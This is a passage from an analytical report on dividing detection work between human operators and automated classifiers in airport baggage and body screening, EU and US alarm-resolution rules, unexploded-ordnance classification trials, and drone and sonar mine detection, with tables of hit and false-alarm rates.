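If a bag is stopped only when the inspector and the model both reject it, as in alarm-only viewing, the miss rate rises to 13.7%, higher than for either alone.

Huang and colleagues report a miss rate of 3.9% for this arrangement, which they call "Clear-priority", but that rate is inconsistent with their own counts. They credit the pair with catching all 8,288 contraband images that the model rejected. The inspectors had cleared 840 of those, and under the stated rule an inspector's clearance is final, so the pair caught 7,448. The error matters because the paper presents Clear-priority as the best-balanced method and recommends it for busy sites such as urban railways at peak times.

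Even with the corrected figure, the inspectors' review of flagged images worked better than raising the model's threshold would have. When the model flagged an image, they upheld the alarm for 90% of the contraband images and only 10% of the harmless ones. Raising the threshold until the model's false-alarm rate matched the pair's 1.9% would have left a hit rate of about 70%, assuming equal-variance normal distributions, compared with the pair's 86%. In the electronics experiment, by contrast, review achieved little more than a higher threshold would have. The inspectors in this dataset were judging objects they saw many times a day, which probably explains much of the difference.

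### Allowing either to reject

Huang and colleagues report a hit rate of 100% for "Reject-priority", a rule that rejects a bag if either the inspector or the model rejects it. This result was unavoidable because their table has no row for contraband that both missed. All 19,495 images that both cleared are counted as correct clearances.

The missing row can be roughly estimated. The model missed 339 of the 7,787 contraband images that the inspectors caught, or 4.4%. If it was equally likely to miss the ones that the inspectors overlooked, there were about 38 more that neither caught, and the pair's true miss rate was about 0.4%. The real rate could be higher, because images that are hard for people are often hard for software too. The expert could also have overlooked an item that was hard to see.

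Under this arrangement, inspectors would view only the 20,579 images that the model had cleared, 39% fewer than before, but the checkpoint would open 14,324 bags instead of 9,011. At the inspectors' average of 21.2 seconds an image, the extra searches would outweigh the time saved if each took more than about 53 seconds. That average is total operating time divided by the number of images, so it probably includes waiting, and the true break-even point may be lower.

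Neither combination was tried at a checkpoint. The inspectors made their decisions without seeing the model's, and the researchers combined the two afterwards. If the inspectors had known which images the model had cleared, they would probably have found fewer of the 339 items it missed.

The results are even less informative about bombs. About one image in four contained contraband, and all the model's recorded rejections fell into five common categories. Inspectors also rejected 144 images for rarer items, which Huang and colleagues say the model was less able to identify. The overall miss rate can therefore be low even when the miss rate for the items that matter most is high, because those items are too rare to affect the average much.

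### Body scanners without image readers

US airports have already stopped using people to read the images from body scanners, which can reveal objects under a passenger's clothing. The TSA sped up installation of the scanners after a man tried to bomb a Northwest Airlines flight on 25 December 2009. At first, an officer in a separate room studied each image and told colleagues at the checkpoint whether to search the passenger further.

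Passengers objected to strangers viewing images of their bodies, and in July 2011 the TSA began installing automated target recognition. This software reads the image itself and marks any suspicious area with a box on a generic outline of a person. An officer then pats down that part of the body. Congress required the software, and by June 2013 every body scanner in use at US airports had it, according to GAO's *Advanced Imaging Technology* (2014). One manufacturer could not develop the software in time, so the TSA cancelled its contract and removed its scanners.

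The change was meant to protect privacy, but it also made screening close to fully automatic, because nobody can now use the image to clear an alarm or notice an object that the software missed.

In laboratory tests, the automated scanners had a higher false-alarm rate than scanners with human image readers. The GAO's public report leaves out the rates but says the confidence interval for the automated rate was wide. The automated rate also varied between passengers, so an average can understate it for some groups. It was higher for people who were overweight or obese than for those of normal weight, and higher for people wearing turbans or wigs.

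The TSA had set a limit on false alarms, but this was not one of the key requirements that could lead the agency to reject a scanner. It acknowledged that the higher rate could increase annual staffing costs but had not studied by how much. Each scanner recorded how many passengers it had scanned and how many had set off an alarm. The agency let local managers decide what to do with those records and did not analyse them centrally.

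Even complete records would leave some doubt about which alarms were false. The GAO points out that when an officer pats down the marked area and finds nothing, the outcome looks the same whether the alarm was false or the officer missed an object.

This ambiguity hardly matters for estimating staffing costs. Overlooked objects are probably rare compared with false alarms, so counting every empty search as a false alarm would be only slightly wrong. But the ambiguity makes detection much harder to measure, because the few searches in which an officer missed a weapon or bomb look the same in the records as the many in which there was nothing to find.

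A scanner must be able to handle 150 passengers an hour. At that rate, the drop in pat-downs after the 2023 software update would be from roughly 78 to 39 an hour for each scanner.

### Measuring the scanner and the officer together

The public evidence does not show whether automation increased or reduced detection, because the GAO left its comparison of the two systems out of the unclassified report. Like the National Research Council in 1999, the auditors criticized officials for judging effectiveness from tests of the machine alone.

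Drills at checkpoints could have shown how well officers resolved the scanners' alarms. TSA policy required airports to run them every week with inert bombs and other test items. Yet almost half of the airports with body scanners reported no drill results for those scanners between March 2011 and February 2013. The other airports each reported between 1 and 8,645 drills. Headquarters later tracked only each airport's pass rate, and TSA officials admitted that a director could get a high rate by running a few easy drills.

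DHS OIG's later audit, *TSA Needs to Improve Monitoring of the Deployed Advanced Imaging Technology System* (2020), found the opposite gap. The TSA had not checked the detection rate of its 962 body scanners since installing them, even though equipment can deteriorate in use. As with baggage scanners, officers' routine checks showed only that the machine was working. Local covert tests measured how well officers resolved alarms, but not how often the scanner raised them when it should. The TSA's inspection office sometimes included body scanners in its own covert tests, but it had not assessed the scanners against the detection standard for more than five years.

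Dividing the hit rate of the whole checkpoint by the hit rate of the scanner gives the share of scanner-marked items that officers found, provided both rates describe the same items under the same conditions. For example, if a checkpoint stopped 45% of test items and its scanner detected 90%, the officers found half of the items the scanner marked. The GAO explains that testers hid threats less carefully in laboratory tests of body scanners than in covert tests. A scanner that detects 90% of items in the laboratory may therefore detect far fewer in a covert test, and the calculation would then count threats that never set off an alarm as the officers' misses.

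## Rules on who has the last word over an alarm

Screeners in the European Union may no longer clear an explosives alarm from a recently installed cabin-baggage scanner by looking at the image, while officers in the United States may still do so for checked bags. Authorities in both places are also starting to try software that picks out which cabin-bag images a person needs to see.

### The European rules for cabin baggage

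The current rules on alarms come from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566*, which has applied since 1 April 2023. Airports may screen cabin bags by hand search, ordinary X-ray equipment, EDS, trace detection, or dogs combined with a hand search. They may also use APID software, but only with an EDS.

A screener must view every image from ordinary X-ray equipment. With an EDS, either a screener views the image or APID software analyses it. An airport with APID software can therefore let a bag through without anyone looking at its image, as long as neither the EDS nor the software raises an alarm.

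After an explosives alarm, staff must screen the bag again using an additional method, such as a hand search or trace detection. This also applies when the EDS raises an alarm because an item in the bag prevents it from checking for explosives. After an APID alarm, the screener only has to be satisfied that the bag contains nothing prohibited, and may decide this from the image.

An exception applies to scanners that airports installed before 1 July 2023 and use without APID software. Screeners using these scanners may still clear explosives alarms from the image, unless it is unclear what an article is. In that case, the bag must be checked by an additional method.

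| Equipment | Must a screener view images without an alarm? | May a screener clear an explosives alarm from the image? |
|---|---|---|
| EDS from before 1 July 2023, without APID software | Yes | Yes, if the identity of the article is clear |
| Newer EDS, without APID software | Yes | No |
| Any EDS with APID software | No | No |

Older scanners can keep on-screen alarm resolution with full viewing, but newer ones must use an automated decision. With APID software, an airport can screen for explosives fully automatically and use alarm-only viewing for weapons.

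Adding APID software to an older scanner ends the exception. With the machine and reviewer in the earlier example, the number of second searches caused by explosives alarms on 1,000 harmless bags would then rise from 30 to 150. An airport whose older scanner raises many false alarms therefore has a reason not to add the software.

Under the rules, a person still makes the final decision, but after the second search instead of from the image. The gain in detection therefore depends on how well officers search. If they find only half the bombs in the bags they search again, much of the benefit disappears.

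The published text contains only part of the rule. It refers to additional provisions in a separate Commission decision, which also contains the detailed standards for APID software. The detailed rules are based on the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 300/2008* (2008), under which measures that contain sensitive security information are classified. The regulation also lets member states apply stricter measures if a risk assessment justifies them, so a country could require screeners to view every image even at airports with APID software.

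### Why explosives and weapons alarms differ

The preamble to the 2023 regulation attributes the changes to new threats and new technology, but cites no studies. A plausible reason for treating the two kinds of alarm differently is that a missed bomb can destroy an aircraft, whereas a missed knife almost certainly won't.

The earlier example justified a search whenever the probability of a bomb exceeded one in 600 million. If a missed knife cost $300,000 and a false alarm $5, the cutoff for knives would be one in 60,000. A screener who recognises a harmless object in a clear image may well be sure enough to clear a knife alarm. Probably no one could be sure enough to clear an explosives alarm, because an X-ray image does not show what a material is made of.

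The regulation sets no such number for APID alarms. Screeners must "reasonably ensure" that no prohibited article gets through, which leaves each of them to choose a threshold.

### Amendments since 2023

The alarm rules are part of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), whose current consolidated version dates from 22 March 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1255* (2024) mainly amended its rules on cargo hauliers, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2108* (2024) mainly amended its rules on equipment for screening liquids. The amendments of 2025 and 2026 changed the tests for screeners and equipment, but not who must view images or who may clear alarms.

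*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) changes the certification of screeners from 1 January 2026. Anyone who operates X-ray or EDS equipment must pass a standardised image test at first certification and at each renewal. The test must include images of varying difficulty and every category of prohibited article relevant to the job. The amendment does not require the images to show a machine's alarms, so a screener could pass without being tested on how well they tell true alarms from false ones.

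The same amendment requires airports to test their equipment often enough to notice reasonably soon if detection gets worse. This goes further than the routine checks at US airports, which showed only that a machine basically worked. The testing matters most with alarm-only viewing, because when the scanner or software misses a threat, no screener sees the images of that bag.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) set minimum standards for EDS equipment based on when it was installed. Machines installed before September 2022 must meet at least standard 3, those installed from then until the end of August 2027 must meet standard 3.1, and later ones must meet standard 3.2. These standards are separate from the C1 to C3 series for cabin baggage, but the required hit rates are not public for either series.

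### Checked baggage

The US practice for checked bags, formally the On-Screen Alarm Resolution Protocol, is similar to the European exception for older cabin scanners, but in the US nobody views the images that raise no alarm. In 2023 the TSA had about 1,689 EDS machines for checked baggage and 2,638 trace detectors.

Europe has not extended its new restriction to checked bags either. The 2023 regulation changed the alarm rules for cabin bags and airport staff's belongings but did not change the chapter on hold baggage. A practical reason to treat cabin and checked bags differently is that a passenger at a checkpoint is standing next to the bag and can open it, while a checked bag has to leave the conveyor and go to a separate room.

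With the machine and reviewer in the earlier example, resolving alarms on screen instead of searching every alarmed bag would avoid 168,000 searches a day at the TSA's pre-pandemic volume. Whether that outweighs the additional misses depends largely on the share of true alarms that officers uphold, which only the TSA could measure.

The TSA plans to keep officers in this role. In its roadmap, it calls for a "regionalized" version of the protocol, apparently meaning that officers in one place could review alarms from several airports. This would help with uneven workloads, because airports may be busy at different times. It would not by itself make officers less likely to clear a true alarm.

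### Alarm-only viewing in Europe

The 2023 regulation made alarm-only viewing of cabin bags legal nearly three years before ECAC listed any APID product. One of the two now listed, Smiths Detection's iCmore APIDS, is approved for alarm-only screening with the company's HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX scanner, according to the trade magazine Passenger Terminal Today. The magazine reported in April 2026 that the software had already received national approvals in the Netherlands and Germany. It said the software is meant to let operators skip routine image review and concentrate on bags that need attention.

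ECAC's own list confirms the approval but not how airports use the product. For each product, ECAC names a document that describes the operating procedure but does not reproduce it. The entry for Smiths Detection's software covers two versions of the detection algorithm, and in May ECAC accepted a configuration change that it judged not to affect detection. Such judgements matter more when no one views the images that raised no alarm, because an error could let through threats that a screener might have noticed.

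Frankfurt Airport uses APID software on more than 50 of Smiths Detection's CT scanners, in all its terminals. Airport Industry-News calls it the first European airport to adopt the technology. The German interior ministry set the certification requirements, and the Federal Police tested the system for several months with Fraport, the airport's operator. Alexander Laukenmann, a Fraport executive, said the software helped staff make more precise checks more efficiently. Kerstin Kohlmetz, who heads the Federal Police at the airport, said the joint tests played an important part in the approval.

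Neither of them gave a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. It is also unclear whether screeners at Frankfurt have stopped viewing images that trigger no alarm. Airport Industry-News describes the software as an aid to evaluating images and says staff make the final decisions. That could equally describe screeners who view only the images with alarms or screeners who view every image and use the software as a second opinion.

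### Trials in the United States

The TSA is trying a similar procedure, called "Image on Alarm Only". SeeTrue (2026), which develops the software, announced in June that the TSA had demonstrated it at Nashville International Airport with the Transportation Security Laboratory. The company called this a field operational assessment, meaning that the software was used in actual screening of passengers' bags. The laboratory had selected the software for evaluation in May 2023, and an earlier demonstration had taken place at Harry Reid International Airport in Las Vegas.

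SeeTrue's announcement includes a statement from the company's chief executive but none from the TSA or the airport. It gives no detection results, number of bags or false-alarm rate, and no indication of whether officers also checked the images that raised no alarm. If officers never saw those images, the trial could show how much faster the queue moved, but not how many weapons the software missed, unless testers had also sent known threats through the scanner.

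In July, SeeTrue (2026) announced that its software was the first AI product with TSA certification for use with Analogic's ConneCT scanner. The claim to be first applies only to that scanner. The company also said the software was in use at Indianapolis International Airport and several airports in World Cup host cities, in lanes for TSA PreCheck, which offers quicker screening to passengers the agency has already vetted.

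The July announcement describes software that shows its results on the screener's display, which would work equally well if screeners viewed every image. It does not mention alarm-only viewing, and a certificate for detecting prohibited items does not necessarily allow screeners to skip the images of bags that raise no alarm.

If the TSA introduces alarm-only viewing, PreCheck lanes would be a sensible place to start, assuming the vetting works. The rarer bombs are in a lane, the less is lost by not viewing images of bags that don't set off an alarm. In the earlier example, viewing those images was worth the cost if one bag in a billion contained a bomb, but not if one in 10 billion did.

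### How the EU AI Act applies

The EU's 2024 AI Act affects airport scanners only indirectly. It sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including human oversight, accuracy and record-keeping. But most of the Act does not apply directly to products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, Section B, which include aviation security law. EU lawmakers chose to introduce the requirements for these products through future rules for each sector.

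Article 102 of the EU's AI Act adds a paragraph to Regulation 300/2008 on aviation security. Under that paragraph, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it adopts detailed measures on the approval and use of security equipment that involves AI. The paragraph is in the regulation's consolidated text of 2 August 2026. That text does not list the EU's 2026 omnibus on AI among the amending laws, so the omnibus appears to have left the paragraph unchanged.

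The duty applies when the Commission adopts new measures, so it does not alter the 2023 alarm rules. Its scope is also open to argument. The paragraph repeats the wording of one item in a list of subjects for detailed rules, "technical specifications and procedures for approval and use of security equipment", but the list has a separate item for "requirements and procedures for screening". A rule on who may clear an alarm could belong to either, so a lawyer could argue that the alarm rules concern screening rather than equipment and are therefore outside the AI Act's reach.

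Even if the duty covers them, it is unclear what human oversight would require. Under the Act, people who oversee a high-risk system should be able to override its output and be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Emphasising the ability to override would favour on-screen alarm resolution, which led screeners to dismiss many true alarms in experiments. But an officer who opens the bag and finds nothing can also override the machine, on better evidence than an image provides.

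Alarm-only viewing is harder to reconcile with human oversight because when the machine raises no alarm, nobody sees the image, so nobody can disagree with the machine. An airport could provide some oversight by having screeners check a random sample of these images. With one bomb in a billion bags, a sample would reveal nothing about missed bombs, but it could show how often the software misses knives and other common items. In any case, the Commission has to take the requirements into account but does not have to apply them.

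### What the experiments support

The strongest evidence supports the rule that every explosives alarm must lead to a second search. In the 2018 experiments, screeners and the machine together detected the most threats when the decision was automated. In the 2020 experiment, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on harder targets.

Combining figures from several experiments gives an estimate of the rule's possible effect. The estimate assumes that an EDS has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It also assumes that screeners who may clear its alarms uphold 58% of the true ones and 13% of the false ones, as they did in the electronics experiment when devices were in trays. When screeners view images without an alarm, they are assumed to find 30–60% of the bombs the EDS missed and to stop 3% of the harmless bags. The final assumptions are that the second search finds every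 bomb and that the APID software flags none of the bombs the EDS missed.

| Arrangement | Bombs stopped | Harmless bags searched again |
|---|---:|---:|
| Screeners view every image and may clear explosives alarms | 52–58% | 3.5% |
| Screeners view every image, and every explosives alarm leads to a search | 86–92% | 7.9% |
| APID software replaces viewing, and every explosives alarm leads to a search | 80% | 5%, plus upheld APID alarms |

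On these assumptions, whether screeners can clear explosives alarms matters far more than whether anyone views the other images. If APID software replaces screeners for those images, 6 to 12 more bombs in every 100 get through, but far fewer get through than when screeners can clear explosives alarms. This advantage depends on bombs being hard to recognise. For the easier bombs in the 2025 experiment, screeners upheld at least 87% of true alarms. If they did so here and also found 60% of the bombs that raised no alarm, the arrangement that lets them clear alarms would stop about 82% of bombs, slightly more than the one with APID software.

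These experiments don't support the exception for older scanners. Older machines tend to raise more false alarms, which makes the cry-wolf effect worse. The case for the exception is practical, because CASRA considers it unrealistic to search a fifth of all bags.

The requirement to search again when an article's identity is unclear could make the exception safer. In the 2020 experiment, screeners were less confident about the harder targets, so those who followed such a rule strictly would have sent many more of the bags containing them to a second search. But they only had to decide whether a bag needed a second search, so the experiment cannot show whether screeners would admit to being unsure, especially with a queue waiting.

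The 2019 experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many threats are missed when screeners may clear APID alarms. The aid flagged every gun and knife, but the screeners who had it reported only about 84% of them. A thorough search after each alarm would have found the rest. However, participants could hide the aid's warnings, so they may have missed some targets without deciding to overrule an alarm.

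The same experiment gives an estimate of the hit rate APID software needs for alarm-only viewing to match ordinary screening. Screeners working without the aid found 76% of the guns and knives. If screeners uphold 84% of true alarms, the software must detect about 90% of these weapons to match that result, since 0.90 × 0.84 is about 0.76. The estimate comes from small groups looking at grey images, but a vendor's hit rate, even if published, would not be the checkpoint's hit rate, because screeners dismiss some true alarms.

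The most consequential choice in the 2023 regulation is to let APID software replace the viewing of cabin-bag images, and no published experiment seems to have tested it. Zhou asked students how much they trusted an alarm-only format but did not report their accuracy with it. The closest evidence is Huang and colleagues' airport data, in which more contraband got through when both the model and the inspector had to reject a bag than when inspectors decided alone. However, those inspectors had no extra time for the images the model flagged.

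Extra time might make up for some of that loss. A proper test would hide weapons and simulated explosives in a few bags, send the same bags through checkpoints with and without full viewing, and count the missed items and the searches. The Nashville assessment may have included this comparison, but SeeTrue does not mention it in its announcement.

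## Field trials in landmine, unexploded-ordnance and sea-mine detection

Airports do not open every bag that passes screening, so they cannot count the threats they miss. Trials on old firing ranges come closer to a full count. Crews dig up every buried object that the first survey detected, including those the classifier would have left in the ground, and see how many were munitions.

Unexploded ordnance (UXO) consists of munitions that failed to explode when fired and can still go off decades later. More than 10 million acres of the United States may be contaminated. Metal detectors find UXO along with shell fragments, barbed wire and other scrap. According to the US Defense Department's Environmental Security Technology Certification Program (ESTCP), often more than 99% of the objects crews dig up are not munitions. *The UXO Classification Demonstration at Former Camp Butner, NC* (Cazares,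 Tuley and Ayers, 2011) estimates that digging up scrap may account for as much as 75% of clean-up costs.

### Ranking buried metal

ESTCP began a series of demonstrations in 2007 to test whether sensors and software could tell munitions from scrap before anyone dug. Van and Baptiste (2016), in *Evaluation of Discrimination Technologies and Classification Results*, describe how their company used the method at several sites. A crew first maps the site with a metal detector on a cart. It then returns to each detected object with a more advanced sensor, which sends electromagnetic pulses from several positions or directions and measures how the metal's response fades. Software uses these measurements to estimate how strongly the object responds along each of its three axes. Munitions of the same type have nearly the same response, so analysts can compare it with a library of known types.

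The analysts rank the objects from most to least likely to be munitions and choose a stopping point on the list. In a real clean-up, the crew would dig up everything above that point, including any objects that the software could not analyse or the analysts could not decide about, and leave the rest.

This resembles alarm-only viewing at an airport, because the metal detector raises the alarms and the analysts may clear them without digging. But the analysts have measurements from a second sensor, whereas an airport screener usually sees images from the same scan that set off the alarm.

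Most sites contain too few live munitions to give a reliable hit rate, so ESTCP buried inert munitions and metal stand-ins before each demonstration. The planted objects also test the first survey. At Camp Butner in North Carolina, the metal-detector cart found all 160 of them, while a more advanced sensor used for the same job missed two. Those two misses would have gone unnoticed in an ordinary clean-up, because crews dig only where a survey has detected something.

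### Results at Spencer Artillery Range

Kantsios, Helmlinger and Hall (2013), in *Demonstration of Advanced Geophysics and Classification Technologies on Munitions Response Sites*, classified 1,444 buried objects at a former range in Tennessee. The targets were 107 planted objects, and the excavations found no live munitions. The team made one ranked list by library matching and another with a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples. The table adds up the results from the site's two areas.

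| | Library matching | Neural network |
|---|---:|---:|
| Objects above the stopping point | 518 | 283 |
| Objects below it | 926 | 1,161 |
| Harmless digs avoided, out of 1,337 | 925 (69%) | 1,161 (87%) |
| Targets left in the ground | 1 | 0 |

Library matching would have missed one target, which was 15 places below the stopping point. Kantsios and colleagues attribute the miss to stopping slightly too early. They give the method's hit rate as 99.7%, but 106 of 107 targets is 99.1%.

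These were revised lists. The first versions had missed more targets, and the team learned which ones before trying again. Library matching had missed three:

- One was a large artillery shell of a type that was not in the library. After the team added an example, the match was better than 95%.
- Another was a metal stand-in whose calculated response was almost ten times smaller than a simpler calculation gave, which suggested a fault in the software.
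- The last lay beside two pieces of scrap, and the software treated the group as a single object.

The neural network had missed 13 targets. Most of its training examples came from a range in Wyoming where the soil interfered less with the measurements, so they did not cover the conditions in Tennessee. Training also adjusted the network in steps that were too large, and its errors sometimes grew. The team reduced the step size and added the missed targets to the training data.

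The network's final score is not an independent test, because it had been given the answers for 13 of the 107 targets. Its hit rate on the first attempt was at most 88%. Even an independent test with no misses among 107 targets would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 2.8%, at 95% confidence.

A real clean-up can use the same kind of feedback. The site's managers can plant objects, tell the analysts which ones they missed, and ask for a new list. But to judge the new list, they need other planted objects that the analysts have not been told about.

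The revised network upheld all the true alarms and 13% of the false ones. In the electronics experiment with devices in trays, airport screeners also upheld 13% of false alarms, but only 58% of true ones. The tasks differ too much to compare analysts and screeners fairly, but the results show that people can clear most false alarms without losing many true ones when they have new measurements and time to study them.

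### Results at other sites

Van and Baptiste's company achieved the following results with its own lists. The figures for Massachusetts come from two phases of digging.

| Site | Targets marked for digging | Harmless digs avoided |
|---|---:|---:|
| Camp Beale, first project | 99.2% | 78.2% |
| Camp Beale, second project | 100% | 90.9% |
| Pole Mountain | 100% | 78.5% |
| Fort Sill | 97.5% | 61.3% |
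| Massachusetts Military Reservation | 92.1% and 83% | 78% |

The single miss at Camp Beale happened because the crew had placed the sensor too far from the object. At Fort Sill, all but one of the missed targets were tiny grenade parts that the analysts did not expect to find separated from the grenades. Most of the misses in Massachusetts were illumination rounds, which are fired to light up a battlefield. The analysts did not associate their signal with munitions. Van and Baptiste consider these misses acceptable because the project aimed to remove large munitions that still contained explosive, not every target.

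The method failed at Waikoloa in Hawaii because the iron-rich volcanic soil produced too strong a signal. The team concluded that crews would have to dig up every detected object. A classifier's results at one range are a poor guide to its results at another with different soil, which is a good reason to plant test objects at each new site.

Published summaries tend to feature the best analyses. ESTCP reports that at Camp Beale the portable sensors could be used to identify every target while avoiding more than 80% of digs for harmless objects. At Camp Butner, the best analyses also found every target and avoided 92% or 95% of these digs, depending on the sensor. But these analyses were the best of 54 ranked lists, and a site manager has to choose a method before knowing which will do best.

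*Live-Site UXO Classification Demonstrations* (Cazares, Ayers and Tuley, 2017) gives a fairer picture, reviewing 538 lists from 19 demonstrations. By 2011, most organisations at most sites could find every target while rejecting more than 70% of the scrap. The review's main chart makes lists that missed a target look better than they were. For those lists, it shows how much scrap the analysts could have left in the ground if they had chosen the best stopping point that still caught every target, which they could know only after digging everything up.

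### Marking landmines in drone images

Manual mine clearance is extremely slow. Scientific American describes deminers searching contaminated land inch by inch with handheld metal detectors. Drones can photograph the ground first, but someone must then study the images. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ukraine Is Riddled With Land Mines. Drones and AI Can Help*, developers of detection software estimate that one square kilometre takes about 60,000 images and that an expert needs at least three minutes for each. That comes to 3,000 hours per square kilometre.

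Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears mines in Ukraine, has used software since December 2023 to mark possible mines and other explosive items lying on the surface. A person labels each mark as confirmed, suspect or removed, and can therefore cancel a correct alarm, as a screener can.

In *AI and Non-Technical Survey*, Htut compared two of the organisation's two-person survey teams between 1 August and 8 September 2025. Both teams used drones, but only one had the software.

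| | Without software | With software |
|---|---:|---:|
| Villages or sites surveyed | 11 | 4 |
| Land covered | 1.09 km² | 0.80 km² |
| Total person-hours | 323.5 | 326 |
| Person-hours flying drones | 13.5 | 27 |
| Person-hours analysing images | 44.5 | 46 |
| Confirmed hazardous area | 18,655 m² | 39,072 m² |

The team with the software identified about twice as much hazardous land per hour. Hazardous areas made up 4.88% of the land it covered, compared with 1.71% for the other team, and Htut treats this as evidence of greater accuracy. But the teams surveyed different villages, and the software team's villages may have contained more mines. A larger hazardous area is also not always more accurate. Htut explains that good evidence lets a team draw tighter boundaries, which saves months of unnecessary clearance.

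The team with the software flew its drones for twice as long as the team without it but spent almost the same time analysing the images, so the software may have speeded up the review considerably. Because the trial compared only two teams, differences in terrain or personnel could also explain the result.

Euromaidan Press' *AI-powered drones deliver 800% productivity surge in Ukraine demining surveys* (2025) reported that productivity rose by over 800%. In a version of the paper with data up to March 2026, Htut reports a much smaller increase of 108% in hazardous area identified per person-hour, and finds that the software did not make surveys faster to complete.

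The study did not measure how many mines the software missed or how many correct marks reviewers removed. Norwegian People's Aid could measure both, because clearance teams later search many of the same hazardous areas. For each mine found on the surface, the organisation could check the earlier images to see whether the software had marked it and what the reviewer had decided. By the end of March 2026 it had released nearly 24 million square metres of land in Ukraine and removed almost 1,300 mines, so it may already have enough records to begin. Such a study would not count mines outside the areas searched.

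Armies are trying similar systems. Army Recognition's *British Army tests AI drone for landmine detection* describes drones surveying suspicious ground before soldiers enter it, after which specialists confirm what the software finds. Defense Advancement's *AI Edge Technology Demonstrated for Mine Detection in U.S. Army Exercise* covers a 2026 trial of software from the company that supplies Norwegian People's Aid. The company trained it on 2.6 million drone images from Ukraine with 47,000 confirmed detections, a count that excludes any mine both the software and the reviewers missed.

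### What has to happen before land is released

National mine-action standards require operators to make "all reasonable effort" before they release land. Under the international standard on land release, IMAS 07.11, an operator has met this requirement when further work would be unreasonable given its expected results. This is close to the cost-minimising rule for setting an alarm threshold, but it leaves the costs and probabilities to judgement.

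The work usually proceeds in stages. A survey team first interviews residents and looks for visible evidence such as mines, craters and accident sites, which takes hours or days. If it confirms a hazardous area, other teams investigate parts of the area for weeks or months, and full clearance can take years. If it finds no evidence of explosives, it recommends removing the site from the national database.

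A false mark on a drone image can therefore waste a great deal of work, but later teams have a chance to correct it. A missed mine is most dangerous where the survey finds no other evidence, because nobody may search that land again. The drone software finds only items on the surface, so a lack of marks is weak evidence that no mines are buried there, and the interviews and other evidence will remain essential however good the image recognition becomes.

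A specialist quoted in Geo Week News (2026) says the mine-action community is cautious about AI "because mistakes are deadly". The HALO Trust, a mine-clearance charity, nevertheless hopes to triple the speed of clearance with drones, satellite images and AI, and is working towards clearance vehicles that need no human operator.

### Operators and software on sonar images

Navies search for sea mines with sonar, which forms images of the seabed from reflected sound. Rocks and uneven ground can look like mines or hide them. In *Human in the loop for autonomous underwater threat recognition* (2019), expert operators and automatic classifiers both analysed images from real mine-hunting exercises off the Belgian coast. The researchers measured how uneven the seabed's texture was and used this to map how difficult it was to recognise objects in each area. They then used the map to divide the images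 between the operators and the computer, and concluded that the operator should be an integral part of the recognition system.

A classifier may give a confidently low score to a mine of an unfamiliar type. If people review only the images with uncertain scores, they will never see that mine. Dividing images by seabed avoids this problem when the mine lies in an area assigned to people, but operators then also have to look at many images that the classifier would have got right.

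*On human perception and automatic target recognition* compares several ways of dividing the work between operators and automatic recognition, using data from a mine-search exercise at sea. It reports recognition performance for different levels of operator effort, which a commander with few operators needs to know.

Confirming what was on the seabed is harder than confirming what was in a field, which can be dug up. ESTCP has moved on to underwater test sites for UXO, and the Institute for Defense Analyses, which scored the earlier trials on land, has written guidance for managers of the underwater sites. Some methods from the land trials carry over, but others need replacing because working underwater adds logistical, engineering and safety problems.

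### How the trade-off differs from aviation

If one buried object in 100 is a munition, munitions are ten million times as common as bombs in the airport example, which assumed one bomb in a billion bags. Analysts therefore get regular feedback on true alarms as well as false ones. They also have far more time than airport screeners. At Spencer, the team could reprocess all its measurements with new software before deciding where to dig. Attackers can also adapt a bomb to evade the scanner, which is not a concern with shells fired decades ago.

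False alarms cost more, because crews have to dig up each object as if it might explode. At Spencer, crews had to use explosive charges on two pieces of scrap to make sure the scrap was harmless.

An invented example shows how these differences affect the stopping point. Suppose that a dig costs $200 and that a munition left in the ground has a 1% chance of killing someone. At $6.5 million per life, leaving a munition costs $65,000 on average, so a dig is worthwhile when the probability of a munition exceeds about one in 330. If one object in 100 is a munition, crews without a classifier should dig up every object. If a classifier catches 99% of the munitions and clears 87% of the scrap, only about one in 8,600 of the objects it clears is a munition, and on average those objects are not worth digging up.

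When crews should stop digging depends on who will use the land. If every munition left behind would eventually kill someone, digging up an object would be worthwhile whenever the probability that it is a munition exceeded about one in 32,500, and crews should dig up the remaining objects too. The same ranked list can therefore justify stopping early on a closed range but digging up every object where people will build houses.
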